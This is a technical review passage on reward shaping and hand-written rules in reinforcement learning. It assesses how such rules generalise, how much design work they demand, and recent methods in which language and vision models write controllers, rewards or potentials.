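A policy can fail in a new environment even if the rule that helped train it still holds there. In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) trained an agent to defend a flag in a simulated contest between two marine robots. One type of attacker followed a fixed path without trying to avoid being tagged, while another dodged the defender. The shaping rewarded the defender for getting close to the attacker and penalised it for nearing the edge of the field. Both incentives make sense against either type of attacker.

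A defender trained against one attacker scored much worse against the other, and shaping helped only slightly. Shaping helped far more when the defender trained against both attackers, with one picked at random for each episode. Without shaping, the defender had not settled on a policy after 800,000 steps, but with the shaping bonuses doubled, it learned to play against both in about the time it needed for one.

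Shaping also reduced forgetting. In another test, the defender trained against the easy attacker for 150,000 steps and then against the hard one. Without shaping, its score against the easy attacker fell as it improved against the hard one. The defender trained with shaping also improved against the hard attacker, but it kept its skill against the easy one. The results were similar when the defender trained against the hard attacker first.

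The difference makes sense because shaping acts only during training. The finished agent has only the responses it learned from situations its training opponents created.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies for the training environment unchanged, which limits how much it can help with generalisation. It gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer a policy that would also work elsewhere, so a designer who wants the reward to favour such policies has to use a different kind of bonus.

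Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this with four simulated bodies in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each agent with PPO under the simulator's default physics and tested it on 100 unseen variants, in which two properties, such as mass, friction or gravity, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The bonus was a weighted sum of the agent's observations and actions. A search program trained a policy with each set of weights it tried and kept the weights whose policies earned high task rewards on 25 other variants. The table shows the average task reward on the unseen variants over five trials. The last column is for PPO trained directly on the default environment and the 25 variants.

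| Body | PPO alone | PPO with tuned shaping | PPO trained on all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

Tuned shaping beat PPO alone on every body, although the gain for the Ant was smaller than the spread between trials. Performance dropped sharply when both physical properties were far beyond the range used in the search.

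The experiment does not show that the bonus caused the improvement. In each round, the program trained 60 policies and carried forward the one that did best on the 25 variants. Picking the best of 60 could improve the result even if the reward stayed the same, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The full search also takes about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for PPO alone.

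The rule also did not come from an expert, since the search program found the weights. Very few studies directly test expert rules in held-out environments. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train agents with the same hand-written rule through shaping and through control sharing, and then compare them in environments that neither the agents nor the designers had seen. The claim that such agents generalise poorly is therefore plausible but largely untested, and there is no good evidence that either method generalises better than the other.

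### Doing the design work again

Rosenfeld and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much work a new task takes. They gave students 45 minutes to write a shaping reward for one of two games. In Pursuit, two predators chase prey on an open grid, and most students rewarded a predator for moving towards the prey. Of the 16 shaped learners, 15 beat the ordinary Q-learner. On average, they needed 45 turns to catch the prey during training, while the ordinary learner needed 144.

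The same kind of idea failed in the video game Mario. The princess is to the right, but an agent rewarded only for moving right runs into enemies and falls into gaps. Eleven of the 16 shaped learners did worse than the ordinary learner both during and after training. The students also had less chance to correct mistakes, because each test took up to half a minute instead of a few seconds. They said more time would have helped.

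Three experienced programmers each wrote a shaped learner for one task, with no time limit. This took about 30 minutes for a simple soccer game, three hours for Pursuit and two hours for Mario. All three learners beat an ordinary learner. The Mario programmer combined a reward for moving right with advice to avoid enemies and obstacles, and found that further effort only made the reward worse. The Pursuit programmer tried about a dozen shaping rewards, and the first was the best.

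These times suggest that designing a new rule for a small task can take hours rather than weeks. Each task had only one programmer, so differences in time between tasks could also reflect differences between programmers. All the programmers wrote rules from scratch, so the study does not measure how long it takes to adapt an existing rule to a changed environment.

A rule may need adjusting even when it still makes sense. Kliem and Dasgupta found that doubling the slope of their bonuses reduced training against the hard attacker from about 550,000 steps to 400,000. They report in one passage that the same change worsened performance against the easy attacker, but in another that it brought a small improvement. They conclude that a designer has to retune the bonuses for each opponent.

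A new learning algorithm can also require new design work. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for their food-and-water task with a Q-learner and ranked them by how well the agent did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The two rankings would put a random pair of rewards in the same order only slightly more than half the time. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Among 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations between pairs of different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

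Each result in these rankings averaged only ten runs, and random variation makes rankings look less alike than they are. But some differences were clearly real. When Booth and colleagues reran one reward 1,000 times with each discount factor, the agent accumulated between about 5,000 and 20,000 well-fed steps over training with a factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

The participants' choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. The final reward may still have suited the algorithm the participant was using, but a colleague who uses it with another algorithm may get poor results. Almost all the participants added shaping, even though every available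 algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

Reports of successful learning often leave out the design work done by hand to make the task easier. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Position* that popular robotics benchmarks contain a great deal of this work, which they call environment shaping. It includes choosing the reward, what the agent observes, how its outputs control the motors, where it starts and when an episode ends. To measure the influence of shaping, they removed one hand-made choice at a time, trained an agent with PPO and tested it in an environment with no shaping.

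| Training environment | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hand-made choices | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Only a sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Direct control of motor torques | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |

Replacing the shaped reward hurt the humanoid's performance less than any of the other three changes in the table. At least one hand-made choice did not help, since the robot hand's score rose to 141,155 when it trained with a single goal position instead of a varied set.

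These results weaken the case for treating expert rules as the only part that people must redo. PPO without an added rule may still depend on someone's choice of observations, controls and stopping conditions, and a new robot can make those choices obsolete just as easily. Comparing a shaped learner with an "unaided" one on such a benchmark therefore measures the value of adding one more piece of human design to several others.

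The parts of an environment also depend on each other. Park and colleagues simulated a designer who already knows the best human-made option for each part and improves one part at a time. In all three tasks, this designer could get stuck with a poor combination that no single change would improve, even though changing two to four parts together would. A shaping reward tuned for one set of sensors and motor controls may therefore need retuning when these change, even if the task stays the same.

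## Rules written by language and vision models

Designing each new rule can take a person hours, and a program that writes rules could save much of that time. Researchers have used large language models, which produce text and computer code from written instructions, to write both controllers for action guidance and rewards for shaping. This automates part of the expert's job, but in every method tested so far, people still describe the task and often supply much more.

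### A controller that acts and then fades

In *RLingua*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a Python controller for a simulated robot arm. They used the controller for annealed control sharing, with β shrinking after every step.

The learner is TD3, a neural-network method for continuous actions such as moving a gripper a few centimetres. It trains one network, the critic, to estimate action values, and another, the actor, to choose actions with high values. RLingua adds a term that pulls the actor towards the controller:

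actor loss = −mean Q(s, π(s)) + λ · mean ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here π(s) is the actor's choice of action in state s. The first mean is over steps where the learner chose the action, and the second is over steps where the controller chose the action, a. Chen and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, and minimising that version would train the actor to pick the worst actions.

The imitation term can bias the finished policy. Suppose the best move is 5 cm, the controller outputs 3 cm, and the estimated value falls with the square of the distance from the best move. If λ is 1 and the state appears equally often in both sets of steps, the actor converges to 4 cm. The pseudocode reduces the controller's probability of acting but not λ, so the bias continues after the controller stops acting.

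Unlike Knox and Stone's learner, RLingua's critic trains only on steps its own learner chose, so the controller can help the critic only indirectly, for instance by bringing the arm close to the goal.

Chen and colleagues first tested RLingua on five tasks from panda_gym, a collection of robot-arm simulations. RLingua reached 80 per cent success in less than a quarter of the steps TD3 needed on the reaching task, and less than half on the pushing task. On the sliding and pick-and-place tasks, TD3 improved slowly over millions of steps and RLingua did far better. RLingua matched or beat GPT-4's controller on all four of these tasks. On the fifth, stacking two cubes, both learners rarely succeeded, although the controller alone succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect the task was too long for the learner.

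On twelve tasks from another collection, RLBench, RLingua succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while TD3 failed completely on ten. But Chen and colleagues chose these twelve from 34 tasks they considered suitable, out of 108. They excluded tasks for which GPT-4 could not write a sound controller, such as opening a fridge, where the gripper has to follow an arc. They also excluded tasks that random exploration easily ruins. In stacking cups, for example, a cup dropped on the way usually tips over. They suggest forbidding the gripper to open until the cup is above its target, which would be an action mask.

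In the prompts, experts described the robot, set the format of the answers and listed the variables the controller could use. A user without expertise could then describe the task and comment on the result. GPT-4's first pick-and-place controller opened the gripper whenever the fingers were less than 6 cm apart, so it would have dropped the 4 cm cube right after grasping it. A user only had to remind GPT-4 to hold the object firmly, and it added a check for whether the gripper already held something.

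Such comments were not enough for RLBench, so the prompt included a complete, annotated controller for pressing a button, which GPT-4 adapted to the other tasks. Chen and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's controllers with ones written by people, so the results show the value of a rough controller more than the value of having a language model write it.

### Programs that write rewards

The best-known early systems for writing rewards are Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2023. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), Text2Reward wrote reward code from a summary of the environment and refined it with human feedback. Eureka trained agents on its candidate rewards, then revised them using statistics on how each part of the reward had behaved.

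Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka still needs the environment's source code and a human-defined measure of success. Their system, LEARN-Opt, works from a written description of the machine and the goal. A language model writes the candidate rewards and three programs that judge the trained agents and vote for the best candidate.

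Eureka and LEARN-Opt ran ten times per task with GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. The table gives the average result and the best of the ten, after retraining with four new random seeds.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka: average, best | LEARN-Opt: average, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02, 4.52 | 5.59, 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54, 0.34 | 0.75, 0.39 |
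| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55, 7.82 | 5.30, 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99, 5.90 | 4.46, 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.15, 0.52 |

On average, both systems did worse than the hand-written reward in all five tasks. The best reward from ten searches beat it in four tasks for each system, though often by less than the uncertainty. Cardenoso and Caarls picked that reward with their own measures of success and reported its results on the same four seeds, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh seeds. A user who wants to pick the best of ten also needs a measure of success, which LEARN-Opt was supposed to make unnecessary. Ten searches take at least 400 training runs, since each search tries eight candidates in each of five rounds.

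Work in 2026 has concentrated on searching for rewards more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate rewards as a tree, so that the language model can use results from other branches. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards and tunes them separately. Both papers report better agents than earlier reward-writing methods produced, and Mo also reports that evaluating rewards takes fewer resources.

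A reward that a model writes freely can still change which policy is best. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid this by having GPT-4o write a measure of progress instead. GPT-4o splits a task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object", then writes code that recognises the current step and scores overall progress. Their system, PRM4RL, uses that score as a potential and adds a bonus for success. On two long robot tasks, it succeeded almost every time, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

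The potential may not account for all of the improvement, because PRM4RL also gives the policy the name of the current step as input. The shaping guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, but the printed formula doesn't set it to zero.

### A potential from comparing pictures

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, need no code that describes progress. They build the potential from the answers of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their method, VLM-PBRS, has five steps:

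1. The agent explores without help and saves camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of images and asks the model which image in each pair is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer".
3. A second network learns a score r for each image. It gives the first image of a pair a probability of exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] of being the better one, and training makes the model's answers more probable.
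4. The program sets Φ = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r)), with Φ = 0 in the final state, and recalculates the shaping reward for every stored step.
5. The agent trains on the task reward plus the shaping reward, collects new images, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

If two images have scores of 0 and 1, the second is better with a probability of 73 per cent. Their potentials are 0.45 and 0.66, so moving from the first situation to the second earns 0.99 × 0.66 − 0.45, or about 0.20. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, as Müller and Kudenko's earlier conditions require.

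A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 comparisons, so Müller and Kudenko used small models that fit on one graphics card. They used Ovis2 for four tabletop tasks and Qwen3-VL for three kitchen tasks, and checked the models' answers on 10,000 image pairs per task. Always choosing the same side would be right for 49.5 per cent of these pairs.

| Task | Correct answers | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
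|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |

In the button task, the agent even learned faster than with a hand-written reward, although Ovis2 judged two in five image pairs wrongly. For the window pairs, Ovis2 chose whichever image came second 94 per cent of the time. Because the program shows the images in random order, the errors from this bias largely cancel, and the remaining answers can still guide the agent correctly.

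Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that answered a chosen share of questions correctly, in 20 runs on the door task. Learning became clearly faster once 60 per cent of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, the agent was slower at first but eventually did better than with the task reward alone. This is a harder test of shaping than Syed's false facts, because the potential rewarded moving away from the goal. Since the agent still improved, some of the benefit may not come from the model's knowledge. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus makes the agent explore more, even in the wrong direction.

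VLM-PBRS was compared with RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. Both methods used the same small models and prompts and received the task reward. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. The potential-based form was safer when the models' judgments were this unreliable.

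The method needed less human input than RLingua, but more than a one-line goal. Müller and Kudenko removed coloured markers from the tabletop images and rewrote two kitchen goals to specify which burner and which switch. For the kitchen tasks, they also told the model to compare the state of the target object first and the gripper's distance from it second, and they used the same order to decide which answers were correct. This instruction is an expert's measure of progress written in English, and it may be one reason for the higher accuracy in the kitchen. They also tuned two of the kitchen learner's settings on a hand-written reward.

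### Advice placed in the value estimates

*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* leaves the reward unchanged and puts the model's advice into the action values. Given a code template, a description of the environment and its configuration file, GPT-4o writes a program that lists states, actions and rough values, positive for helpful actions and zero or negative for unhelpful ones. After 5,000 steps of exploration, TD3's critic trains to match these values, and its actor moves towards the helpful actions and away from the others. Ordinary learning follows and can correct errors in the advice.

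This is close to Wiewiora's idea of using a potential as a first guess, except that the guess can differ between actions. It also lets a designer quickly check whether the advice is sensible, because the agent's behaviour changes at once. With a shaping reward, the designer may have to wait for a full training run to find out.

On 20 tasks with robots, drones and simple physical systems, Q-shaping came within 20 per cent of peak performance in an average of 16.87 per cent fewer steps than the best of four standard learners. However, it started 20 agents per task and dropped the weaker ten after a short trial. On the four tasks where the study tested this selection separately, it saved 4 to 41 per cent of the steps, and 17 per cent on average. The selection could therefore account for much of the lead over the standard learners. The advice itself clearly helped on those four tasks, since TD3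 alone failed to reach the target within a million steps on three of them, and TD3 with the advice reached it on all four.

The study compared Q-shaping with Text2Reward and Eureka on only four tasks, all from the tabletop collection. Q-shaping's peak performance was on average 253.80 per cent higher than that of the better of the other two methods. But Eureka is designed to improve its rewards over several rounds, and the study limited it to one round of 16 candidates because each round takes so long.

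### Logical rules before free learning

People can also write the rules themselves but use them only at the start of training. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) does this for three Atari games with a method called H²RL. Under its rules for *Donkey Kong*, the agent climbs when nothing is around, uses the hammer when the level has one, and jumps when a barrel is close. Each rule calls a skill that a separate network has already learned.

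During pretraining, the agent draws its actions from a mixture of the rules and a new network:

π(a | s) = β(s) · π_rules(a | s) + [1 − β(s)] · π_network(a | s)

This is control sharing with a β that depends on the state and is set by a separate gate, using either logical rules or a network. Ye and colleagues then discard the rules and keep training the network on the game's own reward. The table shows average scores.

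| Game | PPO alone | Rules and skills alone | Network after pretraining | Network after free learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 3,247 | 1,186 | 1,802 | 4,759 |
| *Kangaroo* | 14,592 | 1,701 | 2,754 | 131,842 |
| *Donkey Kong* | 4,536 | 860 | 87,780 | 216,793 |

In *Kangaroo*, the player should climb to the top of the screen, but PPO alone learned to stand in a corner and punch enemies for points, and never reached the second floor. The agent that combined rules and network always reached the second floor and got to the third in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for the rules alone. Mediocre rules can therefore lead to a much better policy if they steer the agent away from an early trap and then stop constraining it.

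PPO alone also had much less training, because Ye and colleagues trained each skill with the same settings as the complete agents, including 40 million steps. The method involves more hand-built knowledge. Experts wrote the rules, chose the skills, designed a reward for each one and modified the games to make the skills easier to learn. A version of *Kangaroo* with continuous controls needed its own set of rules. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent may rigidly follow badly designed rules and that later learning may not easily correct this.

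### What people still supply

| Method | What people supplied | Test outside the design tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RLingua | Robot description, variables, hints and feedback; for RLBench, a worked example of a controller | One policy on a real robot |
| LEARN-Opt | Description of every variable, the goal and the stopping conditions | None; new random seeds only |
| PRM4RL | Description of the variables, environment and task; a success signal | None in the main comparison |
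| VLM-PBRS | Goal text, camera view and success signal; for the kitchen, a ranking rule | None |
| Q-shaping | Code template, environment description and configuration file | None |
| H²RL | Logical rules, skills, skill rewards and modified games | None |

Of these methods, only RLingua was tested on a real robot. The arm put cubes into a container, even when someone kept moving a cube with a stick, but Chen and colleagues report no success rates.

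Some of these methods reduce the work of moving to a new task, but much of the design work has shifted from individual tasks to whole environments. With RLingua, the description of the robot stays the same from task to task, and with VLM-PBRS, a new tabletop task needs only a new sentence. However, RLingua needed the worked controller for RLBench, and VLM-PBRS needed the longer prompt for the kitchen.

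None of these studies tested a current model, so they provide little evidence of what the strongest ones can do. RLingua used GPT-4, from 2023, and even PRM4RL, published in October 2026, used GPT-4o, from 2024. VLM-PBRS deliberately used small models. A current model might not drop the cube or need an example controller.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (July 2026) tested four recent coding agents, which write and revise programs on their own, by having them develop heuristics for controlling fluid flows in seven simulated environments. All four had the same prompts, source code and number of trials. Their average normalised scores were 1.13 for Codex, 0.98 for Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini, so a result with one model may not hold for another. Codex cost $11.90 per environment, much less than several hours of an expert's time would cost. But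 the comparison does not measure how much the agents' rules would help a reinforcement learner, through either its reward or its actions.
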